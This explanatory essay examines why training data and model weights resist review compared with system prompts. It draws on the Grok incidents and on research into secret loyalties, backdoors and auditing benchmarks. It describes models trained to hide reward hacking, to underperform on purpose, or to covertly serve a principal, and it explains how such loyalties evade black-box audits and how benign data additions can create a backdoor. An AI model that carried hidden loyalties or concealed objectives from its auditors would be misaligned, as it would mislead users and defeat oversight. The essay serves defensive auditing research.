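# Why training data and model weights are harder to review than text prompts

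## What makes a text prompt reviewable

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what should come next. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI run these models behind chatbots and coding tools, and keep changing them after release. Software companies have long guarded against harmful changes with code review, in which one person proposes a change and another reads and approves it before it reaches users. Developers can review text prompts, the written instructions they give a model, in the same way. This works much less well for training data and for the model's weights, the numbers that training produces. An employee with access to either could exploit this weaker review to give a model a secret loyalty, an undisclosed tendency to advance a particular person's or organisation's interests.

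### Four ways to change a model

The easiest way to change a model's behaviour is to edit its system prompt, the written instructions it receives before a conversation starts. Developers use it to set tone and rules, and to supply facts that the model could not have learned. The programmer Simon Willison, who collects system prompts on his blog, quotes a notice in Anthropic's prompt for Claude Opus 5 about US export controls that took two related models offline in June 2026. This happened after the model's training data ended, so Anthropic added it to the prompt. An edit takes effect as soon as the servers load the new text.

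Training changes a model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it responds. The software turns a user's words into numbers, combines them with the weights through many multiplications and additions, and turns the result back into words. Pretraining, the first and largest stage, sets the weights by having the model predict a very large body of text and adjusting them slightly after each batch of predictions. Fine-tuning adjusts them further to shape the model's behaviour. It may use example answers, people's ratings of answers, or reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and a scoring rule rewards the better attempts. During training, developers save copies of the current weights, called checkpoints.

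A person with write access to the stored files can also change the model without training it, by replacing the weights file or editing some of the numbers in it.

Reviewers of ordinary text rely on two tools, diffs and hashes. A diff shows what changed between two versions of a file, marking lines found only in the old version with a minus sign and lines found only in the new one with a plus sign. A hash is a short fingerprint of a file that changes if any bit of the file changes. The common SHA-256 method turns a file of any length into 64 characters, and adding one comma to a prompt produces a very different result. Both tools also run on files of weights, but a person learns far less from the output.

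### One line about a chief executive

Take an invented company, Larkfield, which sells accounting software and runs a support chatbot. An engineer proposes a new version of the chatbot's system prompt and describes the change as "small fixes to tone". The diff looks like this:

```
  You are the support assistant for Larkfield, an accounting program.
  Answer questions about invoices, tax forms and billing.
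  If you are not sure of an answer, say so and offer a human agent.
+ When Larkfield's chief executive comes up, praise her and leave out any criticism.
  Keep answers under 150 words.
```

Larkfield's release system requires a second employee to approve each new prompt. The reviewer opens the diff and sees one changed line among four unchanged ones. She can read the change herself instead of relying on the engineer's description, and she can reject it or ask who wanted it.

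If the reviewer approves the change to the prompt, it enters the commit log, a history of accepted versions that records the text, author and time of each. In Git, the usual software for this, each entry's identifier is a hash that depends partly on the previous entry's identifier. Rewriting an old entry would therefore change every later identifier, and a colleague with an earlier copy could notice. Finally, a script on the servers compares the hash of the prompt in use with the hash of the approved version. The hashes differ if somebody edited the text after approval.

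This small review rests on four properties of the material, and they are easiest to see by taking them away one at a time.

If the engineer had added a string of meaningless characters that happened to sway the model, his colleague would have seen the addition but had no way to judge it. Material is readable when a reviewer can tell from it what the model is being told to do, even if she doesn't know why. In April 2026, Willison quoted a line from OpenAI's instructions for its coding agent Codex that begins "Never talk about goblins, gremlins, raccoons". A reviewer may not know the reason for that line, but she can tell what it forbids.

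The approver at Larkfield also skipped four lines out of five. She could do this safely because the diff software had compared the whole file and someone had already approved the unmarked lines. If the engineer had put a second instruction in a file that the diff did not cover, she would have approved only part of his change. Completeness means that the reviewer sees everything that changed. Outsiders can get the same benefit if the developer publishes its prompts. Willison had a coding agent turn Anthropic's public archive of Claude prompts into a Git history with invented dates, then used the diffs to describe what had changed between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7.

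She could guess from the words alone that the model would give flattering answers about the chief executive and the same answers as before about invoices. Predictability means that the reviewer can foresee roughly what the change will do, even though nobody can work out a model's exact replies from its prompt. Without even a rough forecast, reading the line could not replace testing it.

Comparing hashes on the server can show that the prompt running there is the one that was reviewed. Without this check, the engineer could submit a harmless prompt for approval and load a different one.

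Software can check completeness and correspondence by comparing files, while readability and predictability depend on what a person understands about language and the model. These four properties do not ensure that anyone reviews the prompt.

### The Grok prompt change of May 2025

Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's AI company xAI, replies to users publicly on the social network X. On 14 May 2025 it began answering unrelated questions with comments about "white genocide" in South Africa, a claim about violence against white farmers that Musk had promoted. An Associated Press report in Newsday (2025) describes this happening in exchanges about a streaming service's new name, video games and baseball. Jen Golbeck, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, posted a photograph from a dog show, asked whether it was true, and got an answer about South African farm attacks.

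xAI published an explanation late the next day, and VentureBeat reproduced it in full. At about 3:15 in the morning, Pacific time, someone had made an "unauthorized modification" to the prompt of the Grok bot on X, directing it to give a specific response on a political topic. The company did have a review procedure. In its words, "Our existing code review process for prompt changes was circumvented in this incident." xAI made three promises. It would publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site that hosts files together with their full history of changes, so that the public could comment on every edit. It would add checks so that employees could not modify the prompt without review. And it would staff a monitoring team around the clock for bad answers that automated systems missed.

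That account comes only from xAI, which, as VentureBeat pointed out, named nobody and gave no details of what the change said or how it got past the approval process. If the account is accurate, access control failed. The offending text was in ordinary language, and a diff would have shown it to any reviewer required to look. A script that regularly compared the running prompt with the last approved one would have raised an alarm by early morning in California, unless the same employee could also switch off the script. Instead, users noticed the change because it was clumsy. Golbeck inferred that someone had hard-coded the reply and mistakenly made it appear far more often than intended. An instruction that took effect only when someone asked about South African politics might have lasted much longer.

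Reviewers can miss even a plainly worded prompt change, as an earlier episode at xAI shows. In February 2025, users noticed an instruction in Grok's prompt to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". Nolan (2025), in *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*, reports xAI co-founder Igor Babuschkin's explanation that an employee had pushed the change without asking anyone for confirmation, and that the company reverted it once people pointed it out. According to eWeek, Babuschkin also said that code reviewers had missed it. The public caught it because xAI did not hide its prompts from users. Babuschkin took this as evidence that the system was working, although users caught the change only after release.

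Publication was therefore the most useful of the three promises, and xAI's record on it is mixed. The company posted its prompts within days, and some later edits are good examples of what a public diff can offer. In July 2025, after users found Grok 4 searching for Musk's opinions before answering controversial questions, xAI added a line telling the model to rely on its own analysis rather than the stated beliefs of Musk or xAI, and Willison (2025) could link to the exact commit.

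A weakness in this arrangement became clear the same month. On 8 July, Grok posted antisemitic remarks and called itself "MechaHitler". Willison looked through the published prompts and identified two lines as the likely cause, including one that told the model not to shy away from politically incorrect claims. xAI then blamed other wording, including a phrase that Grok was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Willison found that this phrase appeared nowhere in the history of the published prompts, so the text he had reviewed differed from the prompt Grok was using. He attributed the discrepancy to xAI copying prompts to GitHub by hand, and urged the company to update the repository automatically whenever a new prompt went live.

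The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025), a comparison of AI companies by a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, credited xAI in November 2025 with regularly releasing the full text of the prompts used across its Grok products. In September 2026, xAI's GitHub page listed the prompt repository as last updated on 18 November 2025, although the company was still updating other repositories and announcing new Grok products. The prompts may have stayed the same, though that seems unlikely with so many product releases, and an outsider cannot tell an unchanged prompt from an unpublished change. Willison no longer counted xAI in April 2026, when he wrote that Anthropic was the only major AI lab to publish the prompts of its chat systems.

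### Where prompt review falls short

Larkfield's prompt was one file, but large products often assemble the prompt from several pieces at the moment of use. xAI publishes templates, which are files with gaps that software fills in for each conversation. OpenAI's Codex automatically adds instructions at the end of a turn when the user has set it a goal. In August 2025, Willison sent GPT-5 only a request for the current date through OpenAI's programming interface and got the right answer, so some hidden text had supplied the date. When he added a system prompt instructing the model to speak French, the language of the answer changed but the hidden text remained. Another user extracted what appears to be the rest of that text, including a setting for how wordy the answers should be.

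The July failure at xAI had a similar origin. According to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), the company traced it to an update of "an upstream code path" and fixed it by removing deprecated code and restructuring the system. Reviewers who read only the prompt file would have missed such a change. KEYT reported that the faulty version was live for 16 hours. Web search makes review even harder because it brings in text that no employee has seen. xAI found that when users asked Grok 4 for its surname, the model searched the internet and picked up the "MechaHitler" meme from coverage of the earlier scandal. Reviewers can also read the templates and the code that fills them, which is laborious but familiar work, but they cannot review future search results in advance.

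The public also has much weaker evidence than an employee that a published prompt matches the one in use. An employee can hash the text on the server, while everyone else has to take the company's word that its web page matches. Even conscientious publication leaves things out. In a comparison of AI developers, the Future of Life Institute notes that Anthropic's public prompts omit the descriptions of the tools the model can use and do not apply to customers who reach Claude through its programming interface. It also found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and three Chinese developers published no system prompts for their frontier systems. The European Union's code of practice for AI developers asks signatories to include the system prompt in a report on each model, which puts a copy on record but does not by itself prove that the model is running with that prompt.

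Predictability is the least certain of the four, even for a prompt in plain English. In April 2026 Anthropic added a limit on wordiness to the prompt of Claude Code, its programming tool. The wording, as quoted by InfoQ (2026), was clear. It told the model to "keep text between tool calls to 25 words or less" and final responses to 100. Weeks of internal testing showed no harm. Anthropic found a 3% drop in quality only when it investigated users' complaints with a broader set of tests, which removed parts of the prompt one by one. It withdrew the line after four days. Anthropic says the damage arose in combination with other prompt changes, so a reviewer who considered the line by itself could not have foreseen it. The loss was small, but the example is useful because nobody was hiding anything and Anthropic had tested the line before release.

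The effects in xAI's July case were far larger. One of the three instructions it blamed was "Reply to the post just like a human, keep it engaging", which most reviewers would approve. The company had to run experiments to find out which lines were responsible, according to its statement quoted in Willison (2025). The programmer Ian Bicking doubted that the prompt explained much, since other companies' models do not turn to Nazism after a small change of wording. If he is right, the same sentence can be harmless for one model and disastrous for another, and a person who approves a prompt is relying on weights she has not reviewed. Good wording also becomes outdated as models change. By July 2026, according to Willison's notes on the team behind Claude Code, long lists of prohibitions could lower the quality of answers from the newest models, and the team had cut its system prompt by 80%.

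Even a perfect review of the prompt would not cover the other ways of changing a model. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) reports tests from April 2025 in which Grok no longer named Musk and Trump as major sources of disinformation, although xAI said that the prompt had not changed. The outlet suspected fine-tuning or some adjustment of the model's output. Different search results could also explain the change, and nobody outside the company could determine the cause by reading the prompt. Babuschkin replied "Good point" when someone called for openness about these other controls.

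The claim to be tested is that all four properties weaken for training data and weights, each for a different reason. Readability weakens because weights are just numbers, and a training example can teach something that its words do not express. Completeness weakens because datasets are too large for anyone to read, and training changes so many weights at once that a diff marks nearly all of them. Predictability weakens because behaviour depends on the combined effect of many examples and may not appear until a particular input triggers it. Correspondence weakens because training again on the same data can produce different weights, so a hash can identify a file of weights but cannot show that it came from the data a reviewer approved.

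## Hidden loyalties and backdoors, and how often tests find them

If people cannot review training data and weights the way they review a prompt, a company could test the finished model instead. AI companies already test new models before release. How well this protects against a malicious insider depends on when the hidden behaviour appears. Some hidden behaviours appear in almost any conversation, while others appear only in circumstances a tester is unlikely to try.

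### Two scales for hidden behaviour

A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only in response to a trigger, such as a meaningless string, a date or a topic. Suppose someone trains Larkfield's support chatbot to recommend a certain bank whenever a message contains invoice number 7741. The chatbot answers every other message normally, so a tester who does not know the number will probably never see the recommendation.

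A secret loyalty always serves a particular actor, called the principal, which may be a person, a company or a government. Someone has created it deliberately and not disclosed it. Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, argue that researchers should study this danger separately from other kinds of tampering. They describe loyalties on two scales, which Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* summarises. (Forethought is a research organisation that studies how people could misuse advanced AI to seize power.) Activation breadth is the range of situations that set off the behaviour, from one trigger chosen by the attacker to any occasion the model judges suitable. Action space breadth is the model's freedom in what it then does, from one fixed action to whatever it judges most useful to the principal. At Larkfield, the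 extremes would look like this:

| | One fixed action | Actions the model chooses |
|---|---|---|
| **Narrow trigger** | Recommends the bank when a message contains invoice number 7741 | Does whatever would help the chief executive when a message contains a code word |
| **Any suitable occasion** | Recommends the bank whenever a customer might need a loan | Looks for a chance to help the chief executive in every conversation |

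The invoice number is a classic backdoor. The code word example is both a loyalty and a backdoor, so the two terms overlap. According to Joe Kwon's *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats*, the main difference is who decides the details of the model's behaviour. The person who plants an ordinary backdoor specifies both the trigger and the response, and the model only has to link them. A fully loyal model starts from a general goal. It has to represent who the principal is and what they want, recognise an opportunity, and judge whether acting is worth the risk of discovery.

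In *AI Integrity*, a report on protecting AI systems from tampering, Banerjee and Aarne (2026) attribute the difference to the model's abilities. They write that the attacker's method may be the same in both cases, and that a technique that produces a crude bias in a weak model could produce scheming in a stronger one.

### Disclosed, accidental or secret

Suppose Larkfield states on its website that its chatbot favours Larkfield's own products. Because this loyalty is overt, customers who dislike the bias can discount the advice or buy from someone else. Kwon and colleagues think governance, market pressure and public scrutiny might be able to deal with overt loyalties, such as directives in a developer's published specification for its models.

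A loyalty disclosed to only some people is harder to classify. The paper's abstract describes a loyalty not disclosed to "operators, auditors, or users", which leaves it unclear whether a loyalty still counts as hidden once one of these groups has been told. If Larkfield's managers and prompt reviewers knew about an instruction to praise the chief executive, customers would still get slanted answers without knowing it.

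Bias can also arise by accident. A model may praise its maker because its training data included a lot of flattering coverage, or because the people rating its answers liked praise for the company. The abstract does not mention intent, so such a model could count as secretly loyal under a literal reading. Forethought's summary of the same paper says that someone must have "intentionally caused" the tendency. This narrower definition is more useful for thinking about insiders, because it covers only cases where there is a culprit.

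The essay *How do intentional secret loyalties differ from other schemer motivations?* distinguishes how a model acquired a goal from what the goal is. In its example, a badly designed scoring rule accidentally makes a model loyal to the chief executive. A test of the finished model may not be able to tell this accident from sabotage. The essay adds that if accidental loyalties are common, they will make deliberate ones somewhat easier to hide. An investigator who finds that a model favours a famous chief executive would have reason to examine the model further, but little evidence that any employee planted the loyalty.

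Grok 4's tendency to look up Elon Musk's opinions, which users noticed in July 2025, is a real case of this uncertainty. Willison (2025), in *Grok*, reproduced it on his first attempt. He asked the model for a one-word answer on whom it supported in the Israel-Palestine conflict, and it answered "Israel". Its displayed reasoning included a search of X for Musk's posts on the subject and a remark that his stance could provide context "given his influence".

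The behaviour was inconsistent. When another user asked the same question, Grok searched for its own earlier statements and answered "Palestine". When Willison asked whom "one" should support instead of whom "you" support, Grok gave a long comparison of the arguments on each side. He also asked Grok for its system prompt and its instructions for the search tool, and neither mentioned Musk. His best guess was that the model had information that xAI built it and Musk owns xAI, which often led its reasoning to Musk's views. He thought there was a good chance that nobody had intended this.

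xAI gave much the same explanation a few days later, in a statement that Fortune (2025) quoted. Asked "What do you think?", the model reasoned that an AI has no opinions, then searched for what xAI or Musk had said so as to align itself with the company. Outside experts were less sure. The Journal's *Musk's latest Grok chatbot searches for billionaire mogul's views before answering questions* quotes Talia Ringer, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, who thought the model most plausibly took the question as a request for xAI's or Musk's opinion. Another expert, who works at the software company Icertis, said that the behaviour seemed "baked into the core of Grok" and that he could not tell how it had got there.

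On this evidence, Grok 4 was not secretly loyal in the narrower sense, because nothing shows that anyone planned the behaviour. It fits the abstract's wording fairly well, though, and Kwon and colleagues appear to mean Grok 4 when they mention a deployed model that systematically consulted one individual's views. "Systematically" is a little strong, given how much the results varied.

Whatever caused Grok's habit of searching for Musk's views, a reviewer could have approved every line of the prompt that Willison extracted without learning about it. xAI quickly added a line to the prompt as a remedy, but the prompt also included a note that "a fix to the underlying model is in the works" (The Decoder, 2025). People outside xAI noticed the habit because Grok showed its searches. If Grok had favoured Musk's views without looking them up, the searches would not have revealed it.

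### Why an insider might prefer training

The Larkfield engineer who tried to slip a line about the chief executive into the prompt had to write it in plain English. Anyone who opened the file could read it, and a customer might see it too, since chatbots often repeat their prompts on request. A colleague could delete it in a minute. A loyalty in the weights isn't written in any sentence a reviewer could read, and it may remain after the prompt is replaced. It can also affect more products, because many can run on the same weights, including those for which customers write their own system prompts.

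Training also has drawbacks for an insider. It takes longer than editing a prompt, its results are harder to control, and it leaves behind datasets, logs and checkpoints. An insider who wants a particular answer quickly would still edit the prompt, as the person responsible for Grok's "white genocide" replies apparently did. Training suits a more patient insider who wants a lasting effect that few people can trace.

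Banerjee and Aarne consider governments the most likely attackers and insiders moderately likely ones, though the groups overlap because intelligence services recruit employees. Outsiders can plant text on the public web and hope a developer collects it for pretraining, but most fine-tuning data comes from private sources, so tampering with it usually requires access inside the company. An insider can also study the company's data filters and write examples that pass them. Banerjee and Aarne think fine-tuning data is probably vetted less strictly than web text, since companies expect attacks from the internet more than from their own staff.

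Banerjee and Aarne worry most about executives. Senior leaders can often override security controls, present unusual access as a business need, and influence the internal reviews that might expose them. If Larkfield's chief executive wanted the chatbot to favour her, the second employee needed to approve the change would work for her. Executives may also have more to gain. Banerjee and Aarne describe a chief executive who uses a very capable model to shape policy and public debate, or who deploys agents that serve her in ways that harm the public. Junior researchers have less authority, but they handle the data and weights directly, and their access attracts less attention.

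### Could it work with today's models?

Kwon and colleagues call the threat serious partly because researchers have already trained loyalties into open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Black-box audits, in which the auditor can only send the model text and read its replies, did not detect these loyalties.

Banerjee and Aarne agree that simple backdoors are feasible now, but they doubt that the most sophisticated loyalties are. They think current models lack the intelligence, agency and awareness of their own situation to scheme on an attacker's behalf. Their report dates from June 2026, and they expected this to change in the near future.

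These positions conflict less than they seem to, because they concern different parts of the two scales. The working examples favour a particular person in a particular kind of conversation, in much the same way each time, which requires no scheming. A model would need far more ability to judge every situation for itself, wait for the right moment and conceal its purpose. Forethought's summary lists building test models across the whole of both scales as research still to be done. Even a narrow loyalty can do serious damage if millions of people use the model.

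People who defend models also have some advantages over a deliberate attacker that they would not have over a fault that arises by itself. *How do intentional secret loyalties differ from other schemer motivations?* sets out several:

- An attacker has to enter the development process somewhere, and the company controls the entrances. It can restrict access, and it can look for traces in logs, data and the history of changes.
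- Attackers have careers, money and freedom to lose, so the prospect of punishment may deter them.
- An attacker needs the model to acquire one specific goal and cannot easily confirm that it has. An executive who handed power to a supposedly loyal system might find that it was pursuing something else.
- A loyal model may need some way to recognise its principal. Testers could exploit this by impersonating likely principals and watching for a change in behaviour.

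Kwon adds in his post that a loyalty planted today would probably have to pass into later models to matter by the time AI systems hold real power. Any attempt to pass it on must go through training data, weights or other parts of model development that a company can watch closely. He also expects a broad loyalty to require more training data than a simple backdoor, which would give data filters more chances to catch it.

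These advantages hold only under some conditions. Logs are of little use if the attacker can edit them or decide who reads them, as an executive might be able to. The essay on loyalties and other motivations concedes that some attackers would accept a high risk of failure for a small chance of controlling a very powerful system. It also points out that an attacker who knows the company's audits can keep adjusting the model until it passes, whereas nobody is doing this to hide a fault that emerges by accident.

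The most important advantage for testing is that defenders can list the plausible principals. Kwon contrasts this with backdoor triggers, which could be almost anything. A tester can check whether a model favours a particular government or its own developer. However, he warns that checking one principal takes much more work than checking one trigger. A tester can check a suspected trigger by typing it in and reading the reply. Checking for a loyalty takes many conversations on different subjects, and the tester must then separate favouritism from ordinary variation.

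Experimental results are less encouraging than Tom Davidson's guess in January 2026 that black-box audits could probably catch a secret loyalty in the models of the time. He made the guess in a rough research note for Forethought, *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning*.

### What auditors found when they had more than the model

Testers find a general political slant fairly easily. It shows up consistently, so Banerjee and Aarne suggest simply asking about sensitive subjects repeatedly. Behaviour that stays dormant, or that a model conceals, is harder to find.

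In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues ran an auditing game to test how well people could find a model's concealed objective. They trained a model to pursue high scores by exploiting flaws in the scoring, which is known as reward hacking, and trained it further to hide this. Four teams investigated the model without knowing its objective, and three of them found it, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026).

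This success rate is weaker evidence about testing finished models than it seems. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) describes the game as giving auditors varying kinds of access. Tools that examine a model's internal activity could recover the hidden objective, while asking the model directly never worked under realistic conditions. Training data also helped. According to the essay on loyalties and other motivations, the auditors identified the objective after finding the data that had implanted it.

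The data would help because an auditor who finds suspicious documents in it has a specific idea to test. With only the model, the auditor must guess what might be wrong and then devise a question that reveals it.

But the game is weak evidence that reviewers can skip the training data and test only the finished model. The successful audit relied partly on the data, which was genuine and available. An insider might delete the incriminating examples or give the auditors a cleaned copy. Customers and regulators usually see no training data.

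Sheshadri and colleagues mention another auditing game, in which teams looked for models that deliberately underperformed on tests. Black-box access was not enough to identify these models. Neither game involved loyalty to a principal, so both measure how hard it is to find hidden behaviour in general.

### A larger benchmark

Human auditors can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. AuditBench replaces them with an AI agent that can repeat the investigation many times. Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours that it rarely discloses when asked. Some are harmless-looking habits, such as flattering the user. One is a secret loyalty that makes the model subtly favour Russia's geopolitical interests in policy discussions.

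The investigating agent runs on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model from October 2025. It exchanges a fixed amount of text with the suspect model, then submits ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. The run counts as a success if any guess is right. The researchers repeated this 16 times for each model and set of tools.

With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. Its best additional tool, which removes the chat format and has the suspect model continue many different pieces of raw text, raised this to 58.0%. This can bring out material that the model leaves out when answering as an assistant. Other tools lowered the success rate. One, meant to make the suspect model's answers more honest, cut it to 22.3%, partly because those answers then described faults the model did not have and the agent pursued them. Tools that read the model's internals helped on some models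 but never beat the best tools that worked through text.

The agent's success varied widely between behaviours. It reliably found flattery, which turned up in ordinary replies. It did much worse on models that gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and treated everyone else normally. This resembles a backdoor whose trigger is the user's employer, and the agent rarely claimed to work there. It did much better with a tool that had the suspect model write the user's side of the conversation. The model produced users who said they were from Anthropic, which gave the agent the clue it needed. With that tool, the agent succeeded in 14 or 15 of 16 runs on the two models tested.

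The success rate also depended on how the researchers had implanted and concealed the behaviour. Averaged across tools, it ranged from 51.3% on the easiest group of models to 22.2% on the hardest, where no tool improved on plain chat by more than about two percentage points. A real attacker who knew this would use the methods that produced the hardest group.

The scoring was generous in not penalizing the agent for nine wrong guesses. A company that received ten accusations about its model would have to investigate all of them. However, a stronger agent than Haiku 4.5 would probably do better. Sheshadri and colleagues found that their agent often ignored a useful tool or drew the wrong conclusion from the right evidence. They also caution that their models may be easier to audit than models whose faults developed more diffusely.

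### Five levels of knowledge

AuditBench includes one loyalty among many behaviours. Lamerton and Roger studied loyalty specifically, using three sizes of Qwen-2.5, an open-weight model. Their loyal models encourage a user to commit extreme acts, such as political violence, when the act would benefit one particular politician and the user has already shown extreme views. Otherwise they behave like ordinary assistants.

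In new conversations that met the condition, the loyalty appeared about 70% of the time at every size. It appeared in at most 1 in 100 conversations about a different politician, and in at most about 1 in 40 when the condition was missing.

Lamerton and Roger then audited the models while varying how much the auditor knew. They used five fixed tests, each with ten hand-written prompts that they ran three times. In the simplest test, they asked the model directly about its loyalties. In two others, they wrote the opening of the model's answer, or of its private planning notes, and the model continued it. In the fourth they dropped the chat format, and in the fifth they had the model write both sides of the conversation. They checked every apparent detection by hand.

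| What the auditor knows | Detection by the fixed tests |
|---|---|
| Models can have hidden objectives | 0% |
| Models can have secret loyalties | 0% |
| The above, and the condition that activates this loyalty | 0% |
| That loyalties exist, and who the principal is, but not the condition | 0–17%, depending on test and model |
| Both the principal and the condition | 18% on the mid-sized model |

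Knowing the condition without the principal did not help, but knowing the principal helped a little. The 17% came from asking the mid-sized model directly, and many other combinations of test and model still found nothing. Across the three main models, tests at this level made 21 detections in 450 attempts, just under 5%. Lamerton and Roger treat the last row as confirming a known answer, since an auditor with that much information has little left to discover.

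Each percentage for a single test and model is based on only 30 replies. A result of 5 in 30 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 7% to 34%, so the study cannot show which test or model size is best. The zeros are stronger evidence, because there were no detections in 3,150 replies across the study's seven loyal models, all five tests and all three lower levels. But those replies came from a small set of prompts, and different questions might detect more.

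A more flexible auditor gave broadly similar results. Petri, an automated tool, holds whole conversations with a suspect model and adapts as it goes. Lamerton and Roger ran 20 Petri audits for each model at each level of knowledge. At every level short of full knowledge, Petri's scores for the loyal models hardly differed from those for the untrained originals. With full knowledge, Petri drew out the loyal behaviour in 40% to 50% of audits of the three main models.

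That result needs a comparison, because the smallest untrained model, which had no loyalty, produced loyal-looking replies in 70% of its audits with full knowledge. Small models are easily led, and a tester who steers a conversation towards one politician and political violence may get a bad answer from a model with no loyalty. The researchers therefore repeated the audit on the mid-sized loyal model with four other politicians substituted for the real principal. The real principal stood out on three of Petri's four scores. The fixed tests detected loyalty to the real principal 18% of the time, compared with 4% to 8% for the other politicians.

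This is good evidence that auditors can confirm a correct suspicion, but much weaker evidence that they can find a problem they don't already suspect. In the same study, Lamerton and Roger had more success when they used another AI model to screen the training data. They also suggest that tools with access to a model's internals may succeed where their black-box tests failed.

### The cost of searching

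Lamerton and Roger describe how an auditor with no suspicion could list the plausible principals and the conditions that might activate a loyalty, then audit every combination of the two. The number of audits is the product of the two lists' lengths, so it grows quickly as the lists get longer.

An auditor who considers 200 principals and 50 conditions would have 10,000 combinations to test. Running 20 Petri conversations for each would take 200,000 conversations, and another model would have to score every one. The list of principals might be complete, since people can name the actors with the means and motive, but the list of conditions is much less likely to be complete. One condition is that the user has shown extreme views, but an attacker could just as well have chosen a profession, a language, a line of code or a date.

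False alarms make this worse. If the test wrongly flagged 1% of combinations, the auditor would have about 100 suspicious results to investigate, and perhaps one would be real. Comparing each principal with similar people reduces false alarms, as it did with the four politicians, but requires more conversations.

A search can also test the right combination of principal and condition and still miss the loyalty. Lamerton and Roger made three further versions of their mid-sized model, and the loyalty appeared in 56% to 65% of new conversations that met its condition. Yet in two versions Petri never triggered it, even when given both the principal and the condition. Petri's improvised conversations were apparently too different from those that activate the loyalty. Seeing no sign of a loyalty in 20 conversations therefore does not rule out a combination, and an auditor who wants more certainty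 must run more conversations for each one, which multiplies the cost again.

Lamerton and Roger say a brute-force search would take too much computation even for moderately broad lists. They recommend starting with the most dangerous principals and reducing the number of conditions, for example by grouping similar ones. This would make a search feasible, but it gives an attacker a reason to choose an unlikely condition.

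A method from October 2026 might make it cheaper to check many principals. Amram (2026), in *Base Models Can Detect Hidden Intentions that Prompted Classifiers Miss*, works with answers that the suspect model has already given. He puts a short description of an assistant in front of each answer, for instance one who secretly wants to harm the user, and measures how probable a base model finds the answer after that description. A base model is one that has been through pretraining only. He then does the same with a neutral description and takes the difference:

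log P(answer | harmful description) − log P(answer | neutral description)

A positive difference means the answer fits the harmful description better. One answer is only weak evidence, so Amram adds up the differences over 30 answers.

Amram's test models had system prompts that gave them a secret desire to harm the user and told them to act helpfully anyway. He removed every answer that looked suspicious, and the method still separated the rest from a normal model's answers with a score of 0.94. The score is the chance that a random batch of answers from the model with the secret desire ranks above a random batch from the normal one, so guessing would give 0.5. When Amram asked GPT-4.1 which prompt had produced the answers, it scored 0.48. In this case, the method worked nearly as well with a base model from a different developer.

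An auditor could score the same 30 answers against hundreds of descriptions, one for each principal, without any new conversations. However, the auditor can only find a match among the descriptions they have thought to write, and similar ones are harder to tell apart. Amram's score for distinguishing a model told to love owls from one told to love trains was 0.96, but it fell to between 0.82 and 0.84 for owls and eagles. Two politicians from the same party may also be harder to tell apart.

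The bigger uncertainty is whether the method would find a narrow loyalty. In Amram's main experiments, the models' secret intention was in the prompt for every answer. He also found the signal in a student model trained on another model's output, so the method may also work on some tendencies in the weights. But a loyalty like Lamerton and Roger's may affect a model's answers only when it is talking to a certain kind of user, and in that case the auditor's 30 ordinary answers would contain nothing to detect.

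## How much training data there is, and what a sample can find

Auditors who could see a model's training data did better than auditors who had only the model. A company could also review the data before training on it, as Larkfield reviews its prompts. Software can easily produce a diff of the old and new datasets by hashing every example and listing those whose hashes appear in only one dataset. This diff is as exact as the diff of a prompt, but it may run to billions of lines.

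Suppose Larkfield's engineer adds 2,000 support conversations to a fine-tuning set that already holds 100,000. His colleague can read the additions in about 33 hours, at a minute each. When she reviewed the prompt, she could safely skip the unmarked lines because someone had already approved them. Skipping the old examples in a dataset is riskier, because new examples can change what a model learns from old ones.

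Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this with bird names in *Homeopathic Learning*. They fine-tuned two small open-weight models on 600 examples in which a user called Michael asks for a bird species and gets a name that went out of use long ago. Afterwards, at most 10% of the models' answers to Michael on other subjects sounded as if a person from the 19th century had written them. The researchers then fine-tuned the original models again on the same 600 examples plus 20,000 in which other users got names still in use. The rate for Michael rose to 72% in one model and 77% in the other, while other users still rarely got such answers. Clarke and colleagues suggest that the contrast leads the model to connect the old-fashioned style with Michael instead of with birds. The 20,000 additions turned a weak effect into a backdoor, even though a reviewer who read only those additions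 would find nothing wrong with any of them.

### From thousands of examples to trillions of tokens

Developers measure large datasets in tokens, the words and word fragments that a model processes one at a time. A token averages about three-quarters of an English word. A university team in Abu Dhabi gives unusually full figures in *K2-Horizon* (2026), which describes six models released with their pretraining data. The largest model was pretrained on 15.1 trillion tokens, and four of the smaller ones on 22 trillion. About 10 trillion tokens of the data are synthetic, meaning that software generated them. The Chinese company DeepSeek used 32 trillion and 33 trillion tokens for the two models in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026).

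Fine-tuning sets are smaller than pretraining sets and vary more in size. Lamerton and Roger trained their loyal models on 60,237 conversations. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, used about 150,000 examples to turn small models into agents that type commands on a computer. The largest *K2-Horizon* model was fine-tuned on 330 billion tokens, more than many research teams use for pretraining.

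### Reinforcement learning has no fixed dataset

In reinforcement learning, the model learns from answers it produces during training. In the *K2-Horizon* procedure, it works on tasks in an environment such as a search engine or a conversation with a simulated user, and a program scores the outcome. The answers depend on the model's weights when it produces them, so a reviewer who has to approve the run beforehand has no file of finished examples to compare.

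The reviewer can still check the tasks and graders beforehand and read the generated answers afterwards. Hu and colleagues used 200 tasks, and their model wrote 16 answers to each task in each of ten passes, or 32,000 in total. One person could read the tasks in an afternoon but would need about three months to read the answers.

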